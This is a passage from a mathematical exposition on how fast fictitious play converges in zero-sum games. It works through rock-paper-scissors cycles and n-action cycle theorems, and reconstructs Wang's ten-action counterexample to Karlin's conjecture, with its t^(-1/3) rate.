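In the example, the moves from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 go down the order. Both players make each move, so the numerator rises by 2 each time. The move from 3 back to 1 goes up the order and adds nothing.

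With $n$ actions, a player can move up the order at most $n-1$ times in a row, so in any $n$ consecutive stages each player moves down at least once and the numerator rises by at least 2. The proof shows that the first $s$ stages take at most about $196s^2$ rounds, so after $t$ rounds there have been at least about $\sqrt t/14$ stages. The numerator is therefore at least about $\sqrt t/(7n)$ at the start of every $n$-th stage.

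The paper suggests that the factor $1/n$ is probably an artefact of the proof. The three-action example fits that view, since its numerator is about $1.09\sqrt t$ and the bound guarantees only $\sqrt t/21$.

### Optimistic, alternating and smoothed play

The paper proves nothing about other versions of fictitious play. Based on experiments, it conjectures that for diagonal matrices the gap is of order $1/\sqrt t$ in alternating play and $1/t$ in optimistic play, where each player predicts that the opponent will repeat the latest action. The paper also notes that it was not known whether smoothed methods converge in general with a fixed step size instead of one adapted to the number of rounds.

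Six years later, Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism Without Regularization*, proved the optimistic rate for 2-by-2 games with a single equilibrium, in which both players use both actions. This includes every 2-by-2 diagonal matrix with positive entries. Total regret stays below a constant however the players break ties, so the gap is of order $1/t$. In matching pennies the constant in their proof is 72.

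Their argument uses the numerator, which never falls in ordinary fictitious play but can fall in optimistic play. In optimistic play, it cannot rise in a round where the players' predictions lead them to the same actions as the true scores after that round would. In 2-by-2 games, the actions match whenever the numerator is large enough. For larger games, they report only experiments. On random 50-by-50 matrices with payoffs between 0 and 1, the average total regret after 10,000 rounds was 13 for optimistic play and 177 for ordinary play. On a 15-by-15 identity matrix, the regret of optimistic play also stayed flat, while that of ordinary and alternating play grew roughly like $\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds.

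The same paper proves that regret under alternating play in matching pennies grows at least on the order of $\sqrt T$, for nearly all starting strategies and any tie-breaking rule. So if the 2019 conjecture about alternating play is true, its exponent is the best possible.

### Why the weak conjecture survived until 2025

The diagonal theorem shows that fictitious play on the identity matrix, the only known slow example, converges at the conjectured rate when each player breaks ties in a fixed order. The slow convergence found in 2014 is therefore not evidence against every form of Karlin's conjecture. Abernethy and colleagues concluded that a more precise version of the conjecture was likely to be true. They also ran fictitious play on 100 random 10-by-10 matrices with normally distributed payoffs, and even the largest gap at each round was consistent with the square-root rate.

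But the proof relies heavily on the matrix being diagonal. Each action affects only one of the opponent's scores, so the row player can move only to the column player's current action. In a general game, one play changes many scores. The players can then go through several different mismatched pairs in a row before they match again, and the weights no longer keep pace with the duality gap. The authors considered doubly stochastic matrices, whose rows and columns each add up to 1, as a next step. They could still control the sum of the weights for these matrices, but could not connect it to the length of the runs.

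So the theorem was good evidence that ties had caused the slow convergence on the identity matrix, but weak evidence about games where one play affects many actions. Lazarsfeld and colleagues wrote in 2025 that little progress had followed, then proved the rate for a second family of games, this time without assuming a particular tie-breaking rule. In July of that year, Wang described the weak form as still open and refuted it in the same paper.

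## Rock-paper-scissors and its n-action cycles: games that satisfy the conjecture

Rock-paper-scissors is the smallest symmetric game in which fictitious play can keep changing action forever. With two actions, every play shifts the difference between their scores in the same direction, so the leading action changes at most once, as Abernethy and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper. In rock-paper-scissors the players cycle through the three actions, and the duality gap has an exact formula that matches the rate Karlin conjectured. In 2025 Lazarsfeld and colleagues proved the same rate for cycles of any length, as long as both players start the same way.

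### Three actions under a fixed order

With the actions in the order rock, paper, scissors, the payoff matrix is

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1&1\\1&0&-1\\-1&1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each play adds one column to the scores. Rock adds 1 to paper's score and takes 1 from scissors's score. Paper adds 1 to scissors and takes 1 from rock, and scissors adds 1 to rock and takes 1 from paper.

Suppose both players start with rock and break ties by choosing rock over paper and paper over scissors. The first nine rounds are as follows.

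| Round | Both play | Counts | Scores | Height | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | paper | 1, 1, 0 | −1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | paper | 1, 2, 0 | −2, 1, 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 4 | paper | 1, 3, 0 | −3, 1, 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | scissors | 1, 3, 1 | −2, 0, 2 | 2 | 4/5 |
| 6 | scissors | 1, 3, 2 | −1, −1, 2 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 7 | scissors | 1, 3, 3 | 0, −2, 2 | 2 | 4/7 |
| 8 | scissors | 1, 3, 4 | 1, −3, 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
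| 9 | scissors | 1, 3, 5 | 2, −4, 2 | 2 | 4/9 |

Paper and scissors are tied after round 3. The players break the tie in favor of paper and play it for one more round, which puts scissors in the lead and raises the height by one point to 2. Scissors and rock are tied after round 9. The players break this tie in favor of rock, the new action, so they switch at once and the height stays at 2.

The first three runs last 1, 3 and 5 rounds. The next three last 7, 9 and 11, and the run lengths continue through the odd numbers. To prove this, suppose that after $t=9k^2$ rounds the counts are

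$$\big(3k^2-2k,\;\;3k^2,\;\;3k^2+2k\big),$$

which gives 1, 3 and 5 for $k=1$. Multiplying by the matrix gives the scores $2k$, $-4k$ and $2k$. The height is therefore $2k$, rock and scissors are level, and the players turn to rock. The next three runs are:

| Both play | Rounds | Scores afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| rock | $6k+1$ | $2k,\; 2k+1,\; -4k-1$ |
| paper | $6k+3$ | $-4k-3,\; 2k+1,\; 2k+2$ |
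| scissors | $6k+5$ | $2k+2,\; -4k-4,\; 2k+2$ |

Together they take $18k+9$ rounds, which is exactly the difference between $9(k+1)^2$ and $9k^2$. Adding the run lengths to the counts gives the same formula with $k+1$ in place of $k$, so the pattern repeats forever. The gap at these times is

$$\mathrm{Gap}=\frac{2\cdot 2k}{9k^2}=\frac{4}{9k}=\frac{4}{3\sqrt t}.$$

The gap is 4/9 after 9 rounds, 2/9 after 36, and 0.01 after about 17,800. Between one of these times and the next, the height stays between $2k$ and $2k+2$, so the gap is close to $4/(3\sqrt t)$ in every late round.

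In rock-paper-scissors, the players' frequencies converge at the same speed as the gap. The only equilibrium gives each action probability 1/3, and after $9k^2$ rounds the shares of rock and scissors each differ from 1/3 by $2/(9k)$, which is half the gap.

### Other ties and other starting scores

The factor 4/3 depends on how the players break ties. Every column of the matrix sums to zero, so the three scores also sum to zero. When the lead changes, two actions have scores near the height $H$ and the third has a score near $-2H$. The third action, which is the next to lead, gains one point per round, so the run lasts about $3H$ rounds.

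Let $r$ be the average rise in height per run. Over $3H$ rounds $H^2$ rises by about $2rH$, which is $2r/3$ per round. Therefore

$$H\approx\sqrt{\tfrac23\,r\,t},\qquad \mathrm{Gap}\approx\frac{2\sqrt{2r/3}}{\sqrt t}.$$

Only $r$ depends on the ties. The table gives the result for several ways of playing.

| What the players do at a tie | Rise in height over three runs | Gap for large $t$ |
|---|---|---|
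| always stay one more round | 3 | $1.63/\sqrt t$ |
| prefer rock, then paper, then scissors | 2 | $1.33/\sqrt t$ |
| prefer scissors, then paper, then rock | 1 | $0.94/\sqrt t$ |
| never face one (four-action version) | 1 | $0.94/\sqrt t$ |
| always move on at once | 0 | $2/t$ |

The four-action version comes from the 2026 paper by Abernethy and colleagues. Both players use the extra action in round 1 and never again. That action's payoffs give rock, paper and scissors fractional starting scores, so no two of them ever tie for the highest score. The next run lasts 8 rounds, and each later run is one round longer than the one before. The exact factor in the gap is $2\sqrt2/3$.

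Any other starting scores that rule out ties between the three actions lead to 0.94 or 1.33. Every play changes the scores by whole numbers, so the fractional part of the difference between two scores never changes. When a new leader overtakes the old one, its lead is the fractional part of the difference between their scores. The three differences around the circle add up to zero, so their fractional parts add up to a whole number, which can only be 1 or 2.

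In the last row of the table, the runs last 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, … rounds, and the height stays at 1. Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that the same happens in longer cycles with equal payoffs if both players start with a single action. So tie-breaking can improve the exponent from 1/2 to 1, as in matching pennies. The rule that achieves this is the same in every round. It favours paper over rock, scissors over paper and rock over scissors, so it is not an order of preference.

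### Cycles with n actions

Lazarsfeld and colleagues study what they call high-dimensional rock-paper-scissors matrices. There are $n\ge3$ actions in a circle, with action 1 following action $n$. Each action beats the one before it, loses to the one after it and draws with all the others. The stakes may differ from pair to pair: action $i+1$ wins $a_i>0$ from action $i$. In matrix form,

$$A_{i+1,\,i}=a_i,\qquad A_{i,\,i+1}=-a_i,$$

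and every other entry is zero. For $n=4$ this gives

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&-a_1&0&a_4\\a_1&0&-a_2&0\\0&a_2&0&-a_3\\-a_4&0&a_3&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

When $n=4$, action 1 draws with action 3, and action 2 draws with action 4. When $n=3$, no two different actions draw, and if all the weights are 1, the game is ordinary rock-paper-scissors.

The table shows fictitious play on the four-action game with all weights equal to 1. Both players start with action 1 and break ties in favor of the lower-numbered action.

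| Action | Rounds in the run | Scores afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 0, −1 |
| 2 | 2 | −2, 1, 2, −1 |
| 3 | 4 | −2, −3, 2, 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 3, −3, −3, 3 |
| 1 | 7 | 3, 4, −3, −4 |
| 2 | 8 | −5, 4, 5, −4 |
| 3 | 10 | −5, −6, 5, 6 |
| 4 | 11 | 6, −6, −6, 6 |

The run lengths are the whole numbers that are not multiples of 3. After $k$ laps, $12k^2$ rounds have passed and the height is $3k$, so the gap is $1/(2k)$, or about $1.73/\sqrt t$.

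The theorem, which appeared in the proceedings of the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory, covers every matrix in the class. If both players start with the same strategy and break ties in the same way, their total regret after $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt T$, so the duality gap is of order $1/\sqrt T$. The starting strategy may be pure or mixed, and the tie-breaking rule may be any rule, including an adversarial one that depends on the whole history. The result therefore supports Karlin's conjecture for these games and, when both players make the same choices throughout, even the strong form, which fails for the identity matrix.

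### Only the next action can catch up

The height rises only when the leader changes, so the proof has to show that changes become rare. In each round where both players use action $i$, column $i$ of the matrix raises the score of action $i+1$ by $a_i$ and lowers the score of action $i-1$ by $a_{i-1}$. All other scores, including that of $i$, stay the same, so only $i+1$ can catch up with $i$.

If the starting strategy is mixed, several actions may be tied for the lead at first, and the players can switch among them only while the height stays at its value after round 1. During that time the gap falls like $1/t$, so if the height never rises, the theorem holds trivially. The first rise puts one action strictly ahead. From then on the lead passes from $i$ to $i+1$, then to $i+2$, and so on around the cycle.

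An adversary who breaks ties in such a game can only decide whether each run lasts one round longer. When $i+1$ ties with $i$, the players can switch now or stay for one more round. If they stay, $i+1$ moves ahead by $a_i$ and they must switch in the next round. If they switch, their first play of $i+1$ takes $a_i$ from the score of $i$, so they cannot go back. On the identity matrix, several actions can tie at once, and Daskalakis and Pan's construction depends on choosing freely among them for many rounds.

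### How the runs lengthen

We number the runs 1, 2, 3, … starting when the cycle begins. Let $\ell_k$ be the length of run $k$ and $h_k$ the height during it. If the players use action $i$ in run $k$, the run lasts until the score of action $i+1$ climbs to $h_{k+1}$, the height at which that action takes over.

The starting point of that climb depends on the previous lap. Action $i+1$ last led in run $k-n+1$, with a score of $h_{k-n+1}$. In the next run the players used action $i+2$, which took $a_{i+1}$ per round from the score of $i+1$. After that, nobody used a neighbour of $i+1$ until run $k$, so its score did not move. Setting the climb equal to the distance gives

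$$a_i\,\ell_k \;=\; a_{i+1}\,\ell_{k-n+2}\;+\;\big(h_{k+1}-h_{k-n+1}\big).$$

The first term on the right is how far action $i+1$ fell behind on the previous lap. The bracket is how much the height has risen over the last $n$ changes of action.

For ordinary rock-paper-scissors this becomes $\ell_k=\ell_{k-1}+(h_{k+1}-h_{k-2})$. Under the fixed order rock, paper, scissors, the height rises by 2 over any three changes, so each run is two rounds longer than the last, as found above. In the four-action example, the third run lasts 4 rounds and the height rises from 1 to 4 over the four relevant changes, so the fifth run lasts $4+(4-1)=7$ rounds.

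Now let all the weights be 1 and apply the identity repeatedly, going back $n-2$ runs each time. Each bracket covers $n$ changes, so the brackets overlap and together they include every rise in height since the cycle began. In the first lap there is no earlier run to refer to, but an action waiting for its turn can only have lost ground. Its score is therefore at most $h_1$, the height at which the cycle began. A score that starts very low only makes the run longer. Altogether,

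$$\ell_k\;\ge\;h_{k+1}-h_1 .$$

Every run is thus at least as long as the total rise in height so far, and each change adds at most 1 to the height. To bring the height up to $H$, the players need at least about $1+2+\dots+H$ rounds, or $H^2/2$. Changes that add less than 1, or nothing, only use up more rounds. The height after $t$ rounds is therefore at most about $\sqrt{2t}$, and the gap is at most about

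$$\frac{2\sqrt2}{\sqrt t}\approx\frac{2.83}{\sqrt t}$$

for large $t$. With equal weights this bound, unlike Robinson's, is the same for every number of actions.

Lazarsfeld and colleagues use induction for this step. They show that $\ell_k\ge\alpha_kh_k-\beta_k$, deriving $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ from their values $n-2$ runs earlier. The induction as printed has a weakness because, with equal weights, $\beta_k$ grows by 1 every $n-2$ runs, so it can become as large as the height and make the bound useless. Keeping the exact identity avoids this problem, and the theorem still holds.

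### Unequal weights

If the weights differ, each step back multiplies the earlier run length by $a_{i+1}/a_i$. The earlier run was on action $i+2$, so the next factor is $a_{i+3}/a_{i+2}$, and the indices keep increasing by two around the circle. The question is whether these factors can shrink the run lengths over many laps.

If $n$ is odd, steps of two visit every action before returning to the start. Over a full round, each weight appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator of the product of the factors, so the product is exactly 1. Within a round, the factors may shorten or lengthen a run, but only within fixed limits, so every run is still at least a constant times the height, minus another constant. The rate $1/\sqrt t$ follows, with a constant that depends on the weights.

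If $n$ is even, steps of two visit only the odd-numbered actions or only the even-numbered ones. For the odd-numbered actions the product is

$$\rho=\frac{a_2a_4\cdots a_n}{a_1a_3\cdots a_{n-1}},$$

and for the even-numbered ones it is $1/\rho$. When $\rho=1$, the argument is the same as for odd $n$. Otherwise the run lengths of half of the actions grow by a constant factor at regular intervals, while those of the other half may stay short. After $t$ rounds there have then been only about $\log t$ changes of action, so the gap is at most of order $(\log t)/t$. This is much faster than Karlin's rate.

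The four-action game with weights 1, 1, 1 and 2 has $\rho=2$. Suppose both players start with action 1 and prefer lower numbers at a tie. On the first four laps, their runs on action 1 last 1, 9, 25 and 57 rounds, and their runs on action 3 last 5, 22, 53 and 118. Both lengths roughly double from lap to lap after the early laps. The runs on action 2 last only 2, 7, 8 and 10 rounds. A short run is harmless here because a very long one always follows it.

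The equilibria also depend on this product. Lazarsfeld and colleagues state that every game in the class has an equilibrium that uses all the actions. This is true for odd $n$, where there is only one such equilibrium. For even $n$ it is true only when $\rho=1$, because otherwise the equations $Ap=0$ have no solution with all probabilities positive. In the example with weights 1, 1, 1 and 2, there is an equilibrium in which both players mix only actions 1 and 3, which is consistent with the long runs on those two actions. The mistake does not affect the proof for fictitious play, which does not use the claim.

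### Gradient descent on the same cycle

Lazarsfeld and colleagues' regret bound for gradient descent with a small constant penalty weight relies on the same cycle. The step size $\eta$ is the reciprocal of that weight, so a small weight means a large step. In each round, each player multiplies the total payoff of each action by $\eta$ and chooses the mixed strategy closest to the result. If one action's scaled total leads all the others by more than 1, the player uses that action alone. If two neighbouring actions are within 1 of each other and the rest are well behind, the player mixes those two.

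The theorem requires both players to start from the same mixed strategy, and puts two conditions on the step size:

- The first condition makes the players move to a single action after one step. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest difference between the payoffs of any two actions against the starting strategy. Then $\eta$ must exceed $1/\gamma$.
- The second condition keeps the changes of action quick. If $a_{\min}$ is the smallest weight, $\eta$ must exceed $2/a_{\min}$.

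The theorem as printed asks $\eta$ to exceed only the smaller of these two numbers, but the proof needs it to exceed the larger.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both players start with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The payoffs against this strategy are −0.1, 0 and 0.1, so $\gamma=0.1$ and the step size must exceed 10. A start closer to equilibrium needs a larger step. The theorem doesn't cover starts at which two payoffs are equal, because then $\gamma=0$, but these starts have measure zero, so a randomly drawn start almost surely avoids them.

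Once the players are on a single action $i$, the scaled scores move just as in fictitious play, only in larger steps, and action $i+1$ catches up. The two actions mix while the difference between their scores is between −1 and 1, a range of width 2. In a round of mixing, the difference changes by $\eta a_i$, which is more than 2, so the players leave the range after a single round. After an opening stretch of at most order $n$ rounds, each change of action involves at most one mixed round. It raises the energy, the counterpart of the height, by at most a constant. The runs again lengthen in proportion to the energy, which gives total regret of order $\sqrt T$. (The proof reuses the induction on run lengths. The exact identity repairs it here too, if one counts the total probability placed on each action instead of the number of rounds.)

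According to Lazarsfeld and colleagues, this was the first such guarantee with constant steps for games larger than 2-by-2. Bailey and Piliouras had proved the 2-by-2 case in 2019.

With moderate steps, the players' behaviour is harder to analyse. Lazarsfeld and colleagues argue that once the energy passes a certain level, at least one action always has probability zero. (Their argument assumes an equilibrium that uses every action, so for even $n$ it requires $\rho=1$.) But the players may still move irregularly between different sets of actions. In a simulation of the four-action game with $\eta=0.3$, they did this before settling into the cycle. It is an open question whether every constant step size gives regret of order $\sqrt T$.

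### Where the proof stops

The theorem for fictitious play applies only while both players choose the same action in every round, which requires them to start with the same action and break ties the same way. If one player opens with rock and the other with paper, or if each breaks ties with a separate coin toss, their action counts can differ. One score vector then no longer describes both players, and the argument about which actions can catch up does not apply. Karlin's conjecture also covers these runs, so the theorem does not fully settle it for these matrices, even for ordinary rock-paper-scissors.

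The proof also depends on each action affecting only its two neighbours. The five-action extension, rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock, falls outside the class because every action beats two others and loses to two. When both players use rock, the scores of paper and Spock rise together, and either may become the highest. The order of the runs is therefore not fixed in advance, and the length of a run cannot be worked out from a single run on the previous lap.

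In slides for a talk on the paper, Lazarsfeld lists other symmetric games as an open problem. The result cannot extend to all of them, because Wang's counterexample is a symmetric game. It couples three copies of rock-paper-scissors so that plays in one copy also change the scores in the others.

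## Three coupled rock-paper-scissors games: a counterexample without ties

Wang's game has ten actions. Both players use one of them in round 1 and never again. The other nine form three blocks, each a copy of ordinary rock-paper-scissors, with small payoffs between blocks. The players cycle through the blocks, staying in each for a while. By the time they return to the first block, play in the other two has changed its scores so that its runs are short again, although all its scores are higher than before. As a result, the duality gap shrinks only like $t^{-1/3}$. No two actions tie for the best score after round 1.

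### The nine-action matrix

Let $A$ be the rock-paper-scissors matrix, with the actions in that order. The nine main actions have the payoff matrix

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}A&B&-B\\-B&A&B\\B&-B&A\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=-\frac1{900}\begin{pmatrix}71&54&75\\54&21&25\\75&25&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

Written out in full, it is

$$M=\frac1{900}\left(\begin{array}{ccc|ccc|ccc}
0&-900&900&-71&-54&-75&71&54&75\\
900&0&-900&-54&-21&-25&54&21&25\\
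-900&900&0&-75&-25&-50&75&25&50\\ \hline
71&54&75&0&-900&900&-71&-54&-75\\
54&21&25&900&0&-900&-54&-21&-25\\
75&25&50&-900&900&0&-75&-25&-50\\ \hline
-71&-54&-75&71&54&75&0&-900&900\\
-54&-21&-25&54&21&25&900&0&-900\\
-75&-25&-50&75&25&50&-900&900&0
\end{array}\right).$$

The game is symmetric because $A$ is skew-symmetric and $B$ equals its own transpose. Every action in block 2 beats every action in block 1, block 3 beats block 2 in the same way, and block 1 beats block 3. The blocks therefore form their own game of rock-paper-scissors, with payoffs of size at most 1/12, compared with 1 within a block. Every row of $M$ sums to zero, so playing all nine actions with equal probability is an equilibrium.

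A play in block 1 changes that block's scores just as in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, raises every score in block 2 a little, and lowers every score in block 3 by the same amounts. If the players stay in block 1 long enough, the scores in block 2 overtake those in block 1. The players then move to block 2, and playing there raises the scores in block 3 and lowers those in block 1.

### The two loops

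Play therefore has an inner loop through rock, paper and scissors, and an outer loop through the three blocks. A phase is the time the players spend in one block before moving on. Phase $k$ lasts

$$108k^2+596k+658$$

rounds, which is 1,362 for the first phase and 2,282 for the second.

The construction needs particular starting scores, which the tenth action will supply. The table shows the scores of rock, paper and scissors in each block at the start of the first four phases, with the active block in bold. It leaves out the setup round.

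| Phase | Rounds before it | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | **17.04, 5.04, 17.04** | −62.85, −25.00, −50.26 | −5, 17, −12 |
| 2 | 1,362 | 8.04, 38.04, −6.96 | **38.07, 26.07, 26.07** | −105.92, −34.08, −88.33 |
| 3 | 3,644 | −160.99, −47.15, −134.41 | 25.07, 63.07, 2.07 | **63.11, 51.11, 39.11** |
| 4 | 7,062 | **92.15, 80.15, 56.15** | −228.07, −64.23, −188.48 | 46.11, 92.11, 15.11 |

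In phase 1 the players start with rock in block 1. The runs last 13, 15, 17, … rounds, up to 73, as in ordinary rock-paper-scissors. The next run, on paper, would have lasted 75 rounds if block 1 had been the whole game. But after 29 rounds the score of rock in block 2 has risen from −62.85 to 38.07, just above the 38.04 of paper in block 1, so the players move to block 2.

Each later phase begins the same way. Rock leads paper by 12 points, so the players use rock for 13 rounds before switching to paper.

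### Why the runs stay short

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors under the fixed order, the height after $9j^2$ rounds is $2j$, and the next three runs last $6j+1$, $6j+3$ and $6j+5$ rounds. During phase $k$, the active block follows this sequence exactly from round $36k^2+12k-12$ to round $144k^2+608k+646$ of the ordinary game. This range starts shortly after round $9j^2$ with $j=2k$ and ends shortly after round $9j^2$ with $j=4k+8$.

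The block's next turn, in phase $k+3$, starts after $j=2(k+3)=2k+6$, much earlier in the ordinary sequence than $j=4k+8$, where the block had stopped. Going back restores faster growth, because the height of the ordinary game grows like a square root and so rises about twice as fast at the start of such a stretch as at the end.

The scores themselves don't go back. Adding the same number to all three scores in a block leaves the best response within the block unchanged, so a block can have large scores and still behave as it did early on. At the start of phase $k$, the active block's scores are

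$$s(k)=\Big(2k^2+\tfrac{298}{27}k\Big)\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}4k\\4k-12\\12-8k\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second vector holds the scores of ordinary rock-paper-scissors at the point where the block starts. The first is a common level, which makes up most of the height when $k$ is large. (Wang's formula for the common level has a misprint, 290 for 298. The starting scores that the paper gives for block 1 agree with 298.)

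At the start of phase 100, for example, the height is about 21,500. Runs at that height last about 64,500 rounds in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, but in phase 100 they last between about 1,200 and 2,450 rounds, apart from the shortened first and last runs.

### The matching equation

For the cycle to repeat forever, the other two blocks must change a block's scores by exactly the right amounts between its turns. Let $q(k)$ list how often the players use rock, paper and scissors in phase $k$:

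$$q(k)=\begin{pmatrix}36k^2+200k+237\\36k^2+200k+213\\36k^2+196k+208\end{pmatrix}.$$

Follow one block from the start of its turn in phase $k$ to the start of its next turn in phase $k+3$. Its own plays add $Aq(k)$ to its scores. The next block's turn adds $Bq(k+1)$, which is negative, and the third block's turn adds $-Bq(k+2)$, which is positive. The result must be the right starting point for phase $k+3$:

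$$s(k)+Aq(k)+Bq(k+1)-Bq(k+2)=s(k+3).$$

This is Wang's central equation, written with vectors instead of coefficient matrices. Phase $k+2$ is longer than phase $k+1$, so the rise exceeds the fall by an amount linear in $k$. Substituting the numbers gives the following changes.

| Change in score | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the block's own turn | $-4k-5$ | $4k+29$ | $-24$ |
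| During the other two turns | $16k+68.1$ | $8k+34.1$ | $12k+51.1$ |
| Total | $12k+63.1$ | $12k+63.1$ | $12k+27.1$ |

During the block's own turn, paper pulls far ahead of rock. The other two turns raise rock by twice as much as paper, because the first row of $B$ sums to twice the second. Over the whole lap, rock and paper gain equally, so rock is again 12 points ahead. Scissors gains 36 points less, which is the change needed to start at $2k+6$ instead of $2k$.

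The first three phases in block 1 show this. At the end of phase 1, paper is 30 points ahead of rock and 45 ahead of scissors. By the start of phase 4, rock leads paper by 12 and scissors by 36. All three scores are much higher by then, but they are closer together.

Only the total over a lap has to restore the block. During the lap, its scores fall far below zero. For example, block 1's rock is at −161 when phase 3 begins and gains 253 points during that phase.

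### Timing the handover

The matching equation assumes that the players leave each block after exactly the right number of rounds. In fictitious play, only the scores determine when they leave, so the next block must take the lead in the last round of the phase and not earlier.

At the end of phase $k$, paper leads in the active block with a score of

$$2k^2+\tfrac{514}{27}k+17 .$$

The score of rock in the next block is then higher by exactly $1/27$, or about 0.037, in every phase. Each round in which the players use paper adds $54/900=0.06$ to this score, so rock is about 0.023 behind one round before the end and overtakes in the final round, as required.

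The next block must also stay behind during the rest of the phase. Counting back from the end, the score of rock in the next block falls by at least 0.06 per round. The active block's height also falls, but more slowly. It does not rise in the last $8k+21$ rounds, and even at the earliest point the construction uses, $j=2$, three runs take 45 rounds and raise it by only 2, or about 0.044 per round. Paper and scissors in the next block end the phase about 12 points or more behind the leader. On average their scores rise at least about as fast as the height, so apart from small fluctuations they are no closer earlier in the phase.

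The block that the players have just left is only $1/27$ behind at the handover, but it can't return to the lead before its turn because its scores now fall in every round, while the height never falls.

Wang states a stricter timing condition, that every entry of $-B$ must exceed the lead of $1/27$ (about 0.037), but the smallest printed entry is $21/900$ (about 0.023). The proof also uses a rise of $1/12$ per round where the correct lower bound is 0.06. Neither error affects the result, because only the action about to take the lead has to gain more than $1/27$ in the final round.

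These facts complete the proof by induction. If the scores at the start of phase $k$ are right, the active block follows ordinary rock-paper-scissors for the whole phase, and the next block becomes active on time. The matching equation then gives the right scores for phase $k+1$, with each block one place further in the cycle.

### How the search found the numbers

Wang found $B$ by a brute-force computer search, not by deriving it from a general theory. The search went through possible stretches of the ordinary game until it found one that satisfied both the matching equation and the timing condition.

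Once the start and end of the active block are fixed, the unknowns are the six independent entries of the symmetric matrix $B$ and the two coefficients of the common level $ak^2+bk$. Once $s(k)$ is subtracted, both sides of the matching equation change linearly with $k$, so matching two coefficients for each of the three actions makes the equation hold in every phase. This gives six linear equations for eight unknowns.

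The timing takes away most of what is left. For the chosen stretch, the next block's lead at the end of phase $k$ is

$$a(k+1)^2+b(k+1)+4(k+1)-\big(ak^2+bk+8k+17\big)=(2a-4)k+a+b-13 .$$

If $a$ were not 2, this lead would grow or shrink from phase to phase, and the handover would eventually come too early or too late. So $a=2$, and the lead is $b-11$, which must be positive but smaller than what the next leader gains in one round.

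Because $B$ is symmetric, however, the six equations have a solution for only one value of $b$, which depends on the chosen stretch. Most stretches give a value outside the narrow permitted range. The one Wang found gives $b=298/27$, just above 11. The entries of $B$ must also all be negative, so that the next block always rises and the previous one always falls. Even then, one number in $B$ remains free, so the entries 71, 54 and 21 are partly a matter of choice.

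### The tenth action and the offsets

In ordinary fictitious play all scores start at zero, so the players need some way to reach the starting scores in the first table. The tenth action, the setup action, supplies them. Since each play adds a column of the payoff matrix to the scores, Wang puts the required scores into the setup action's column:

$$M_{\text{aug}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&-u^\top\\u&M\end{pmatrix}.$$

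The vector $u$ contains the nine starting scores, each raised by about 62.85 to make them all positive. Raising them equally does not change any comparison among the nine actions. After both players use the setup action in round 1, its score is zero and the other nine actions have the scores $u$. Every later play lowers the setup action's score, while the height never falls, so the players never use it again.

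The ties within the blocks remain. Under the fixed order, ordinary rock-paper-scissors has a tie at every change of action, and the construction relies on breaking these ties in favor of rock over paper and paper over scissors. To remove them, Wang adds $2\delta$ to $u$ for rock, $\delta$ for paper and nothing for scissors in each block. Any $\delta$ between 0 and $1/1800$ works, and the printed matrix uses $\delta = 1/2700$.

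The offsets stay in the scores forever. Apart from them, scores within the active block differ by whole numbers, so the offsets are too small to reverse a strict lead, but they break ties in favor of the right action. Between blocks, the smallest margin, just before a handover, is about 0.023, while the offsets are at most about 0.001. The sequence of plays is therefore the same as before, but every best response after round 1 is unique.

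Some entries of $u$ are large. The setup action loses $215689/2700$, or about 79.9, against rock in block 1, and this is the largest payoff in Wang's matrix. It loses only $1/1350$ against rock in block 2.

### From phases to the rate

Adding up the lengths of the phases before phase $k$ gives its starting time, again without the setup round:

$$T_k=\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\big(108j^2+596j+658\big)=36k^3+244k^2+378k-658 .$$

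The height at that time is

$$H=2k^2+\tfrac{406}{27}k .$$

The next phase raises the height by $4k+17$ while the players are in the block, and by another $1/27$ at the handover. Each phase takes on the order of $k^2$ rounds and adds on the order of $k$ to the height. Over $k$ phases, this adds up to order $k^3$ rounds and a height of order $k^2$.

For large $k$ only the leading terms matter. With $t\approx36k^3$, we have $k\approx(t/36)^{1/3}$, and therefore

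$$\mathrm{Gap}=\frac{2H}{t}\approx\frac{4k^2}{t}\approx\frac{4}{36^{2/3}}\,t^{-1/3}\approx0.367\,t^{-1/3}.$$

The same constant holds in the middle of a phase. The height never falls, so it lies between its values at the start of this phase and the start of the next, and the relative difference between those values goes to zero as $k$ grows. The extra round and the 62.85 points from the setup action also become negligible.

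Wang also simulated the ten-action game and measured a gap of about $0.36\,t^{-1/3}$, which agrees with the calculated constant to within about 2%. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic was accurate enough because the best score always has a clear lead after the first round.

The next table gives exact values for the ten-action game, including the setup round and the common increase in the scores.

| Start of phase | Rounds played | Height | Gap | Gap times $\sqrt t$ | Gap times $t^{1/3}$ |
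|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,363 | 100.9 | 0.148 | 5.5 | 1.64 |
| 10 | 63,523 | 413.2 | 0.0130 | 3.3 | 0.52 |
| 100 | about 38.5 million | 21,567 | 0.00112 | 7.0 | 0.378 |
| 1,000 | about 36.2 billion | 2,015,100 | 0.000111 | 21.2 | 0.368 |

If Karlin's conjecture held for this game, the values in the fifth column would stay below some constant. The value at the start of each phase falls until phase 8, about 36,000 rounds in, and then rises without limit, roughly as $0.367\,t^{1/6}$. A simulation stopped at phase 8 would show the gap shrinking faster than the conjecture requires. Even after 36 billion rounds, the value is only about six times its minimum.

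Dividing the matrix by 79.9 puts every payoff between −1 and 1, the range Wang assumes in the introduction, and makes the gap about $0.0046\,t^{-1/3}$. Abernethy and colleagues have since found a game with the same rate that has seven actions instead of ten.

### The first round

According to Wang, the lower bound holds "regardless of the tie-breaking rule". This is true from round 2 onwards, because no ties occur. But in round 1 all ten actions tie with a score of zero, and the proof requires both players to choose the setup action.

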